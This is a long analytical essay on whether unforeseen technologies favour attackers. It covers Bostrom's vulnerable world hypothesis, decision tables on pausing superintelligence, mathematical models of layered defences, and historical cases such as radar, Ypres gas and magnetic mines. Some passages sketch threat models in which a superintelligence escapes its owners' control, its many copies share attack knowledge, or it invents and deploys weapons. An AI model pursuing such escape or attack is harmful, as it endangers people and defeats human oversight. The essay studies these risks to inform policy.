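Bostrom's worry about unknown technology is more careful than PauseAI's. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back.

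To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard had no way of knowing how hard a bomb would be to make when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret but can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments might ban physics research or confiscate glass, but somebody would eventually rediscover the method, and many cities would be destroyed.

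Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world like the present one, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

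Easy nuclear weapons are only one way a technology could make the world vulnerable. A technology could also give powerful states an incentive to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to do small harms that add up to a catastrophe, as in a far worse version of global warming. Or it could cause a disaster by accident, for example if the safety calculations for a physics experiment had a hidden flaw. The last two cases don't need an attacker, so the world could be vulnerable even if defence were easier than attack in every war.

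Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Ignorance of future technologies supports this view much better than it supports the stronger claim that we're at a disadvantage. People who don't know which technologies remain to be invented can't rule out one that would by default destroy civilization, but they also can't say that the next one probably would. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned about the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

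Nielsen is much more worried. He calls a cheap, simple and immensely destructive technology a "recipe for ruin", and he thinks people or AI will probably find one eventually. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so one spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. The danger would seem absurd until the inhabitants understood the chemistry. The example makes it plausible that a planet could have an unsuspected recipe for ruin, but it isn't evidence that Earth does.

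Nielsen argues that a catastrophe could be easy to cause even if it has never happened by chance. Chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas an attacker who understands chemistry can search for dangerous ones deliberately. He calls the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and treats the two as ends of a continuum. Where a world falls on it depends partly on circumstances, such as whether people are already immune to a disease, and partly on the order of invention. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which would matter far more if it arrived before many countries had long-range missiles. Nielsen says that his own expectation rests on intuition, and that physicists and chemists tend to share it more than economists do.

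A recurring claim in these essays is that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", meaning that the same knowledge helps people do good and harm. Nielsen gives the example of gene therapy, which often uses a modified virus to carry genes into a patient's cells. Knowing how such viruses infect people and evade the immune system would help both medical researchers and somebody planning a pandemic. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, tried to limit this risk in its AI model Evo 2 by leaving out of its training data all viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The model was very bad at generating viruses that infect humans. Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that further training on such viruses would remove the safeguard, and medical companies have a commercial reason to do that training.

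The dual-use claim, that the same knowledge has both harmful and protective uses, is plausible but doesn't by itself favour attackers, since a great deal of new knowledge should then produce plenty of both. Nielsen reaches his pessimistic conclusion by adding that institutions are slow and that some weapons may have no affordable defence. He also thinks making AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because an obedient superintelligence could serve a doomsday cult.

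### Choosing without knowing the odds

Even if defenders are at a disadvantage, that alone does not show that nobody should build a superintelligence. People would have to choose without knowing how likely a disaster is. Bostrom gives an example of a similar choice. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Suppose they had instead found a 1% chance that it would, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler might go ahead.

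This simple version of the choice about superintelligence uses invented payoffs. A good outcome is worth 100, a disaster −900, and never building a superintelligence 0. Waiting ten years for a good outcome reduces its value by 5.

| | No disaster | A disaster that ten years' work would prevent | A disaster that the work would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −900 | −900 |
| Wait ten years, then build | 95 | 95 | −900 |
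| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One way to choose without probabilities is to take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule nobody should ever build a superintelligence, because the worst outcome is 0 if nobody builds it and −900 if somebody does. This is PauseAI's conclusion, and it requires no estimate of the risk. But the rule would also forbid any invention that might conceivably cause a disaster, which is the same complaint as the one about quantum mechanics. The rule also favours never building only if that option is safe. If a superintelligence would have prevented some pandemic that people cannot stop by themselves, never building also has a worst outcome of −900, and the rule cannot choose between the two options.

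If a rival is going to build one anyway, only the first two rows apply, and their worst outcomes are equal. Bostrom notes that many people would prefer an unavoidable disaster to come later, which might favour waiting.

The alternative is to weigh each outcome by its probability. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster if people build now, and *q* the share of that risk that ten years' work would remove. Waiting is better than building now when

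995*pq* > 5(1 − *p*).

At a 1% risk, the ten years would have to remove about half of it to be worth the wait. At a 10% risk, removing about 4.5% of it would be enough. The average payoffs for a few combinations are:

| Chance of disaster (*p*) | Share removed by waiting (*q*) | Build now | Wait ten years | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 90 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 100% | 90 | 95 | 0 |
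| 10% | 25% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | −100 | −54 | 0 |

Every option except never building can be the best choice when the risk is quite low. If waiting removes a quarter of the risk, never building is best only when the risk is above about 13%. The exact figure means little because the payoffs are made up, but someone who thinks extinction is far worse than −900 will get a much lower threshold.

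A rival can make building now the better choice even when delay would be very productive. In the second line of the table, waiting is worth 95. If there is a 10% chance that an enemy gets there first, an outcome worth −200, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 200 = 65.5, which is less than the value of building now. This is roughly the fear that Bostrom attributes to the leaders of the bomb project. The argument depends on a rival really being close behind, and a state that overestimates its rival could take a terrible risk for no reason.

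### Halt, slow down, deter or defend

People who agree that the future is uncertain disagree about what to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated among the challenges people should prepare for, whereas PauseAI treats such technologies as a reason not to build superintelligent AI.

A halt has the advantage that nobody needs to know which inventions are dangerous. But it has to bind everyone, and enforcing it could itself be dangerous. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, imagines the United States and China taking over the entire AI supply chain to prevent anyone from building an unauthorised superintelligence. According to the post, this would make the world reasonably secure against black-ball AI technology, but the rest of humanity would be at the mercy of two governments.

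Bostrom considers an even more intrusive system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene before anyone can finish a weapon. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He does not recommend it outright, and says he has left most of its drawbacks for others to weigh. The system could help against individuals with easily made weapons, but it would do little to prevent war between two states that would each gain from striking first. He thinks preventing that would require much stronger global governance.

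A less drastic policy is to slow down selectively. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, it helps if the protective ones come first. But he admits that the principle makes little sense if people have no clue whether a technology will be dangerous before they invent it. There are clues for new viruses, and for self-replicating machines that engineers have described. There may be none for a technology that nobody has conceived of, so the policy helps least in the case PauseAI stresses.

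Other people would rather deter rivals. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect other states to sabotage its project. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the idea interesting but says it is both necessary and sufficient only under various assumptions. If it worked, it would make waiting safer by reducing the chance that a rival builds superintelligence first. But it is aimed at states and could not deter a superintelligence that had already escaped its owners' control.

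Nielsen prefers to speed up safety along with everything else, which he calls "coceleration". He argues that markets supply too little safety because many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it, so new institutions would have to fill the gap. He is optimistic about this project but doesn't think it can handle everything, because there may be recipes for ruin that beat any defence. His extreme example, a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, seems implausible to him, but he thinks an easily made self-replicator that is very hard to stop is a real possibility. The only protection against a weapon that beats any defence would be to prevent people and AI systems from developing it. If no such weapon is possible, a permanent halt would mean giving up many useful inventions, including defences, to avoid dangers that people could have handled.

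## Mathematical models of attack and defence

Even when two sides know equally little about what is coming, one can suffer more from it than the other. The usual reason, which PauseAI gives for software, is that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to close them all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about AI and organisations that lag behind in computer security, makes the same point.

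The claim is easy to turn into a formula. Suppose the defender has closed each weakness with probability *d*, independently of the rest, and the attacker finds *k* weaknesses. The chance that all *k* are closed is *d*ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is open is

1 − *d*ᵏ.

With *d* = 0.9 and *k* = 20, this comes to about 88%. A defender who closes 99% of weaknesses still has an 18% chance of leaving at least one of the 20 open, and would have to close 99.95% to reduce that chance to 1%.

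Defenders who don't know all their weaknesses can't calculate what share they have fixed, but software testers have a way to estimate it. They plant 100 errors in a program and have a tester look for errors. If the tester finds 70 of the planted errors and 70 others, then probably about 30 genuine errors remain. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of a textbook by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes this method and warns that it assumes the undiscovered errors are like the discovered ones, which is almost always too optimistic. The estimate is still useful for unknown instances, such as next year's software flaws, but it has no equivalent for technology nobody has conceived of, because testers can't plant errors that nobody has thought of.

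Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* objects that the one-weakness claim sorts systems into secure and insecure, which makes every large system insecure. Gaynor says that good defenders think more like economists. The formula does have this fault, because it counts any open weakness as a defeat, even one that leads only to an office printer or costs more to use than the target is worth.

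### One tester against an army

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives a more extreme example. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. Brian has to stop him by finding the bugs first. The software has 1,000,000 bugs. A tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular bug, but would find some bug about every 1,000 hours.

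Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one bug. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. He tests 10,000 times as much as Paddy and finds 10,000 bugs, but these are only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. (The 2001 paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from its other figures. The textbook chapter has the correct numbers.) Brian would need about 690 million hours of testing to have an even chance of finding Paddy's bug.

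Paddy and Brian search blindly through the same program, and Paddy is no cleverer than Brian. The example therefore shows how shared ignorance can favour the attacker, which the bare unknown-technology argument failed to show. But this result depends on there being a very large number of weaknesses, any one of which is enough, and on the two sides finding different ones. Software engineers can count bugs, but nobody has a comparable count of the ways a superintelligence might defeat humanity.

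Anderson considers three things that might help Brian. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but Paddy could make up for that with 100 helpers. Second, a single repair might remove a whole class of bugs. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might eliminate all the overflows. Third, Brian could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to find every bug in it, though Anderson doubts that software companies would accept this, because it would make applications harder to write. The compiler and the small core work because they reduce the number of separate weaknesses, which Brian can do without knowing which bug Paddy has found.

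### Putting defences one behind another

The one-weakness formula describes a building with many doors side by side. If the doors stand one behind another, the attacker has to get through every one. Suppose there are *m* layers, and each stops the attack with probability *q*, independently of the others. The attack succeeds with probability

(1 − *q*)ᵐ.

An attacker facing a layered defence has to get past every layer. If there are ten layers and each independently fails half the time, about one attack in a thousand gets through. Compounding probabilities put the defender at a disadvantage in the earlier case, but here they put the attacker at a disadvantage.

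The strength of a layered defence depends on whether its layers fail independently. Someone who has learned to pick one lock can pick ten of the same design. An unforeseen method of attack is especially likely to defeat many layers at once, because the people who built them all had the same familiar attacks in mind. For example, if ten safeguards each require a different official's permission, a machine that influences brains might defeat all ten.

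To see how much this matters, suppose there is a chance *u* that the attacker has a method that bypasses every layer. The probability of success becomes

*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*)ᵐ.

If *u*, the share of attacks that use a method nobody planned for, is 1%, then ten layers that each independently stop half of the known attacks let through about 1.1% of all attacks instead of 0.1%. Ten more layers of the same sort would reduce this only to 1.0001%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the unplanned-for method.

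Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modelled what would happen if AI let attackers make huge numbers of attempts that really differed from one another. Today's mass attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because they are copies of one attack. In Lohn's model a target has *n* defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, and attackers make *N* independent attempts. The chance of at least one breach is

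*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ.

For example, if an attack must get past ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Against five million attempts, about 16 more defences of the same quality would keep the chance at 0.1%. Each added defence more than doubles the number of attempts the attackers need, so a relatively small increase in defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

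None of the defences has to hold if each one delays the intruder long enough for somebody to notice. Lohn writes *λ* for the rate at which defenders detect an intruder at each defence and *τ* for the time an intruder takes to get past it. The chance of passing one defence unnoticed is exp(−*λτ*), and the chance of at least one breach is

*L* = 1 − (1 − exp(−*nλτ*))ᴺ.

The chance of a breach is extremely sensitive to the product *λτ*, which measures the speed of detection relative to the speed of attack. With 20 defences, a million attempts and *λτ* = 1, the chance of a breach is about 0.2%. Doubling the number of attempts raises it to 0.4%. Halving *λτ* instead makes a breach almost certain, and the defender would need 40 defences to bring the chance back to 0.2%.

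If AI speeds up attack and detection equally, *λτ* stays the same. Faster attackers can still make more attempts in a year, but in this model about 14 extra defences would offset a millionfold speed-up. Lohn thinks it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more. A disk encrypts at the same rate whether a person or an AI gives the command, and an attacker who sends a fraudulent email has to wait for somebody to open it. Defenders can also slow attacks down on purpose, for example by limiting file transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

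An unforeseen method would matter mainly through *λ*. If defenders don't recognise an attack, *λ* could be close to zero at every layer, and no number of layers would help. This is how strong uncontainability would appear in the model. It is a severe assumption, though, because defenders would have to miss the intruder's effects as well as its method. Defenders who don't know how an intruder got in can still notice what it has done, though perhaps too late.

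Extra layers of defence also help less against attackers who learn. In the models so far, an attacker who gets through nine defences and fails at the tenth has to start again from the first. Lohn also considers attackers for whom a defence, once beaten, stays beaten. They need about *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* attempts to get through, so doubling the number of defences only doubles the number of attempts. The target's safety then depends on detecting attackers before they get through. Suppose there are 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through undetected is under 5%. Raising the detection rate to 10% cuts this to about one in a hundred million. If a new method instead lowered the detection rate to 1%, a single attacker would have about a 6% chance of success, and at least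 one of the 100,000 would almost certainly get in.

For these figures, Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, for fear that defenders will overhear and repair the damage. That is reasonable for rival criminal gangs but doubtful for 100,000 copies of one AI. Lohn also leaves out the fact that a repair made after one attack often stops other attackers too, which helps defenders.

### What happens when both sides spend more

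AI may simply give both sides more of what they already have, such as drones or labour to look for software bugs. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines how this could affect the offence-defence balance, using one model of invasion and another of software attacks.

In the invasion model, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a border. The defender doesn't know where, so the best it can do is spread its forces evenly. The attacker masses its forces at a few points, up to a limit beyond which troops get in one another's way. To break through at a point, the attacker needs a larger force there than the defender has. Suppose there are ten points and each side has one unit of force. The attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through, and can send at most one unit to each point. If it sends its whole force to one point, it faces a tenth of a unit there,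 loses two-tenths of a unit and gets eight-tenths through.

In the software model, the attacker and defender look for flaws separately and at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If there are *N* flaws and each unit of effort finds one, an attacker with effort *A* can expect to have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws against a defender with effort *D*, as long as neither side has found them all. The table gives results for both models when the two sides make equal effort, with ten points on the border and ten flaws in the software.

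| Effort on each side | Force that breaks through the border | Flaws known only to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides invest little, the defence has many gaps and extra resources help the attacker to exploit them, but when both invest heavily, the defender leaves few gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest France in 1940 as an example. The Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the Germans exploited the gap. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might well have done better.

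The defender never learns where the attack will come, but at the bottom of the table it still wins because it has enough resources to cover everything. In these models, then, a defender without this knowledge needs more resources, but defence is still possible.

Anderson's example is near the top of the table, where more effort helps the attacker. If Paddy and Brian both had 100 times as many hours, Paddy could expect to hold about 37 bugs that Brian had missed, up from one. With 1,000 times as many, Paddy would find about 1,000 bugs, but the expected number Brian had missed would be about 0.05. That would take Brian ten billion hours of testing a year. No army could hire that many testers, but AI systems might be able to do the work.

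Eric Rescorla, who discusses Anderson's argument in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, claimed that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender. If so, more searching by both sides would strongly favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe say their model agrees with his analysis when effort is low enough. They add that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searching does, which would help defenders. Measured data on software flaws are needed to determine how often both sides find the same ones.

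The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold, though it can also appear without them:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- Enough spending lets the defender fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of spending, there are gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and a breakthrough at any point is worth having.

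Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80% of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles produce two hits on average, and 1,000 produce 200. In principle the ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would interfere with one another long before the wall was complete. Adding missiles on both sides therefore seems to favour the attacker, however many each side already has. The answer is less clear for drone swarms. Defending drones can hover, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think the drones might eventually fill the air around a target, though they are far from certain.

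They leave attacks with pathogens to later work. For any weapon a superintelligence might invent, the important question would be whether defenders can afford to cover everything. The table also assumes that both sides' spending grows together, so a defender whose spending lags far behind might never reach the lower rows.

### When the attacker can add to the list

All of these models start with a list of possible attacks that the defender must cover, such as attacks at ten points on a border or through a fixed number of bugs in a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new software flaws appear during the period they study, and say that very good search tools would decisively favour defence only if defenders found flaws faster than new ones appeared. *System Evaluation and Assurance* likewise points out that programmers may not remove old bugs as fast as they introduce new ones.

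Suppose 100 new flaws appear every year, and each year the defender finds a share *c* of all open flaws. The number open before each year's search settles at 100/*c*, which is 200 if the defender finds half of them and about 111 if it finds 90%. More effort can no longer bring the number to zero, because next year's flaws don't exist yet. AI could also change how many new flaws appear each year. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Lohn has concluded in other work that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but may also help them design products with fewer weaknesses.

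*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a race in which new flaws keep arriving while defenders find and patch them and attackers exploit them. Depending on the rates of these processes, the expected number of exploits either levels off or grows without limit. A defender with fixed resources can minimise the number of exploits and withstand more attackers by dividing those resources correctly between finding flaws and patching them. The paper holds the arrival rate of new flaws constant to isolate the effect of giving each side better AI, but an inventive attacker would change that rate.

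Another approach is to let the defender know only part of the list. *CyGym* (2025), which describes a simulator for studying attacks on computer networks, notes that conventional models assume each side knows everything the other could do, which is false for zero-days. Its simulator divides attacks into those the defender knows and those it doesn't. An unknown attack joins the known set once the attacker has used it and the defender has discovered and analysed it. This models unknown instances well and shows why a surprise may work only once. But whoever runs the simulation still has to write down every attack, including those meant to surprise the defender, so the model can't include unconceived technology.

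Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish between technology that increases the quantity of existing forces, technology that changes how an existing kind of conflict works, and technology that creates a new kind of conflict. Their result about growing investment applies only to the first type. A weapon nobody has yet conceived would probably create a new kind of conflict, and nobody could tabulate its outcomes beforehand.

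Defenders can slow the arrival of new software flaws by writing less code or better code, because most of these flaws come from code written on their own side. New weapons come from the attacker's research, which defenders can slow only by controlling the attacker's access to resources such as laboratories and computing power.

A very simple model shows the effect. Suppose that in any given year there is a probability *a* that the attacker invents a method that existing defences don't cover and that is enough to win. Over *t* years the chance that this happens at least once is

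1 − (1 − *a*)ᵗ.

With *a* = 2%, the chance over 20 years is about 33%, and no amount of spending on defences against known attacks reduces it. If the defender also had general precautions that stopped 90% of new methods, the chance would fall to about 4%. PauseAI's conclusion follows if *a* is high and general precautions are weak, but both are assumptions that the model does not help estimate. Without general precautions, *a* = 0.01% gives a risk of 0.2% over the same 20 years.

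The model also assumes the asymmetry it was supposed to explain, because only the attacker in the model invents anything. Defenders can invent things too, such as Anderson's compiler.

Which side gets to a new method first may then matter more than how many methods there are. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how advances spread as AI becomes cheaper to train. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let more people reach any given level of ability, but they also let the biggest spenders go further, so those spenders tend to discover new abilities first. If they are on the defenders' side, they have some time to find an attack and prepare for it before anyone else can use it. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not be enough in fields such as biotechnology,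 where even a superior AI might be unable to defend against a weaker one. If the leader is itself a hostile superintelligence, the attacker has the lead time instead.

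## Historical cases of unforeseen weapons

How long an attacker's lead lasts and how much harm the attacker does with it have to be estimated from real cases, because no formula can supply these figures. Past wars offer some evidence of how well people judged weapons in advance, and more evidence of what happened when a new weapon surprised them.

### Two forecasts about bombs

In *A Fear for the Future*, a 1932 speech to the British House of Commons, Stanley Baldwin warned that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing. "The bomber will always get through," he said, and he claimed no expert in Europe would disagree. Baldwin had been prime minister twice and had sat for years on the committee that oversaw British defence.

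Baldwin based his argument on the volume of sky that defenders would have to cover. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to patrol sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. He asked his listeners to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog and to calculate how many aircraft it would take to catch a few bombers passing through.

He left the calculation to them, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose a fighter pilot in cloud can see a tenth of a mile in every direction and flies at 200 miles per hour. In the two minutes a bomber takes to cross the sector, the pilot searches about 0.2 of its 100 cubic miles, or 0.2%. The defenders would need about 330 fighters in the sector for an even chance of finding the bomber. Three would be enough if someone on the ground could keep telling the pilots which cubic mile the bomber was in.

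Radar did something like this. In February 1935, little more than two years after the speech, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins picked up radio echoes from a bomber flying near Daventry. By the start of the war in 1939, a chain of radar stations watched Britain's eastern and southern approaches. In 1940 the stations let the air force send fighters towards raids instead of having them search for the enemy, and the Germans failed to win control of the sky by day.

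Stanley Baldwin's 1932 warning that "the bomber will always get through" proved close to true in the Second World War, especially at night. But he wrongly concluded that "the only defence is in offence", meaning that each side could save itself only by killing the other's civilians faster. In 1937, British planners expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days of a war, but German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians in six years.

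Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008) calls Baldwin's speech one of the most misunderstood famous speeches. The debate was about disarmament, and Baldwin wanted the world to abolish its air forces if it could. He recognised that this would be difficult because any country with airliners has potential bombers. Much like PauseAI, he argued for giving up the technology because there was no defence against it.

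Baldwin also made the mistake that the symmetry objection describes. He called the potential of air warfare "incalculable and inconceivable", and he predicted that if governments limited the size of aircraft, scientists would try to make a walnut-sized bomb as powerful as a large one. He assumed that scientists would invent new weapons for attackers but no new defences. Yet a German engineer, Christian Hülsmeyer, had already used radio echoes to detect ships in 1904, which is the idea behind radar. In the terms used here, Baldwin overlooked an unbuilt technology that relied on known physics.

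Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, did much better in March 1940. In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they told the British government that a bomb could be made from a rare form of uranium. They wrote that no material or structure could resist it and that no effective shelters were available for large-scale use. They thought the best reply would be a threat to use a similar bomb, so Britain should start work at once in case Germany already had. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* points out that the two men discussed strategy in a way that anticipated the Cold War, although they disclaimed any competence in it.

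The 1940 Frisch–Peierls memorandum underestimated both the power of an atomic bomb and the difficulty of building one. Frisch and Peierls expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, but the Hiroshima bomb was about fifteen times as powerful. According to a note added in 1994, their estimate of the uranium needed was about 30 times too small. They thought that separating the uranium might take several months in a plant too small to attract attention. The first bomb took five more years, and the American plants employed tens of thousands of people.

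These errors concerned how hard the bomb would be to make and how powerful it would be. They did not affect the conclusion about shelters, because no ordinary building survives next to something as hot as the inside of the sun, however much uranium the bomb needed. Frisch and Peierls also wrote that the amount of uranium was the weakest part of their argument, and that the bomb would be harder to build if the true figure was larger.

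Both forecasts said that a defence was impossible. Baldwin's depended on nobody inventing a better way to locate aircraft. The claim about shelters depended on how much energy the bomb releases and how much matter can withstand, which inventors could barely change. That claim was also narrower, because it left open whether anyone could shoot down the aircraft carrying the bomb and treated a counter-threat as a form of protection. Engineers have since used similar reasoning from known physics to study self-replicating machines.

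Two forecasts are too few to show how often such reasoning succeeds, particularly when people remember them because of how they turned out. Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that other physicists had used much the same data to argue that a uranium bomb was impossible. Their memorandum is good evidence that people can sometimes judge a technology before it is built, but they wrote it about fifteen months after the discovery of fission. Nobody could have written it in 1925, because nobody had yet conceived of the bomb.

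### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along about six kilometres of front and let the wind carry the gas to the French trenches. The historian Simon Jones puts the number killed at between 800 and 1,400, and attributes the often-repeated figure of 5,000 to Allied propaganda. Many more fled, and by nightfall the Germans had gained about four kilometres, the largest advance since trench warfare began. But their commander, who had seen the attack mainly as a diversion, had no reserves ready to go further.

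People had imagined gas weapons before the First World War. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* traces the idea back to a peace conference at The Hague in 1899, which urged countries not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The French had fired tear gas in August 1914, and the Germans had tried irritant shells against the British and the Russians, with little effect. The British knew about the preparations at Ypres several days beforehand but assumed the attempt would fail. According to *Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918), a medical editorial, the first reports "were scarcely credited".

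The intelligence scholar Efraim Kam distinguishes being surprised by an innovation you didn't know about from misjudging one you knew about. *Prediction and Intelligence*, the first chapter of a book on battlefield surprise by the Israeli officer Meir Finkel, gives examples of both. The Japanese torpedo at Pearl Harbor was unknown to its victims. Egypt's anti-tank missiles in 1973 were a known type, but how the Egyptians used them surprised Israel. The gas attack at Ypres was also a misjudgment. More intelligence about the gas cylinders would not have helped the British much, because they lacked a correct idea of what the gas would do.

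After Germany's first chlorine attack, on 22 April 1915, the Allies quickly worked out how to protect soldiers, since chlorine was a common industrial chemical. Scientific American reported that June that Britain had sent the scientist J. S. Haldane to France to investigate the gas and look for protection against it. On 24 April, Canadian troops with improvised protection held the Germans to a small gain. In May the British army issued pads of cotton waste soaked in chemicals, which left some soldiers half choked. In June it issued 2.5 million treated flannel hoods that worked. A British officer later claimed that the army was protected within three weeks, but two months seems a fairer estimate.

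The British expected the Germans to use phosgene next, and had hoods treated against it by the time the Germans did so in December. In July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, which burns exposed skin, so a mask was no longer enough. Countermeasures stopped gas from deciding the war, but by the time it ended, gas had killed or injured roughly 496,000 people from France, Germany, Britain and the United States, according to 1914-1918-online's estimates.

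Russia faced the same weapon and recovered much more slowly. A Russian chemist who worked on the problem claimed that the first large attack in the east poisoned seven or eight thousand men in one night and killed most of them. Distribution problems and an incompetent bureaucracy then delayed effective masks, and heavy losses continued. Russia also took more than a year to retaliate. The science was no harder in Russia than in Britain, so the difference must have come mostly from industry and organisation.

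### Magnetic mines in 1939

Ordinary sea mines of the 1930s floated below the surface on cables, and minesweepers cleared them by cutting the cables. In the autumn of 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines around Britain. These lay on the seabed, with no cable to cut, and exploded when a ship's steel hull disturbed the magnetic field above them. In November mines of all kinds sank 27 merchant ships, and a magnetic mine put the new cruiser HMS Belfast out of service for almost three years.

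On the night of 22 November 1939, a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine onto tidal mud near Shoeburyness, at the mouth of the Thames. John Ouvry, a British naval officer, took it apart the next day with a small team. Once scientists had examined the mechanism, the navy could fit ships with electric cables that cancelled most of the ships' magnetic field. By the spring of 1940 it also had minesweepers that towed long cables and sent pulses of current through them to set off the mines at a safe distance. The navy had these countermeasures about four months after it recovered the first intact mine, and about six months after Germany laid the first one.

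The British were lucky to find a German magnetic mine, though Germany was laying so many that Britain would probably have recovered one eventually. The British already knew the principle, because they had laid their own magnetic mines in 1918, but they had to learn the details of the German design, such as how large a disturbance would trigger it. The mine was therefore closer to an unknown version of a known technology than to a technology no one had conceived.

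In 1940 Germany introduced mines triggered by sound, and the British found ways to sweep those too. Germany also developed a mine triggered by the change in water pressure under a ship, but held it back until 1944, partly for fear that Britain would recover one and copy it.

### How surprised armies recover

In both cases the defenders lost little in the first attack compared with what they had left. The gas attack at Ypres killed about a thousand men out of armies of millions, and the 27 ships lost to magnetic mines were around 1% of Britain's merchant fleet. If Germany had waited until it could use gas along the whole front, or fill every British harbour with magnetic mines in one week, the defenders would have had much less opportunity to learn.

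Human attackers often waste the surprise of a new weapon. Michael Handel's *Technological Surprise in War* opens with the complaint that inventors don't know what soldiers want, and soldiers don't know what science could give them. The chemists at Ypres had a weapon that could break the line, but the generals had so little faith in it that they kept no reserves to follow it up. A superintelligence that both invented its weapons and planned their use would not have this problem. It would still have to decide whether to trust a weapon it had never used on a large scale, which is one reason armies first use new weapons on a small scale.

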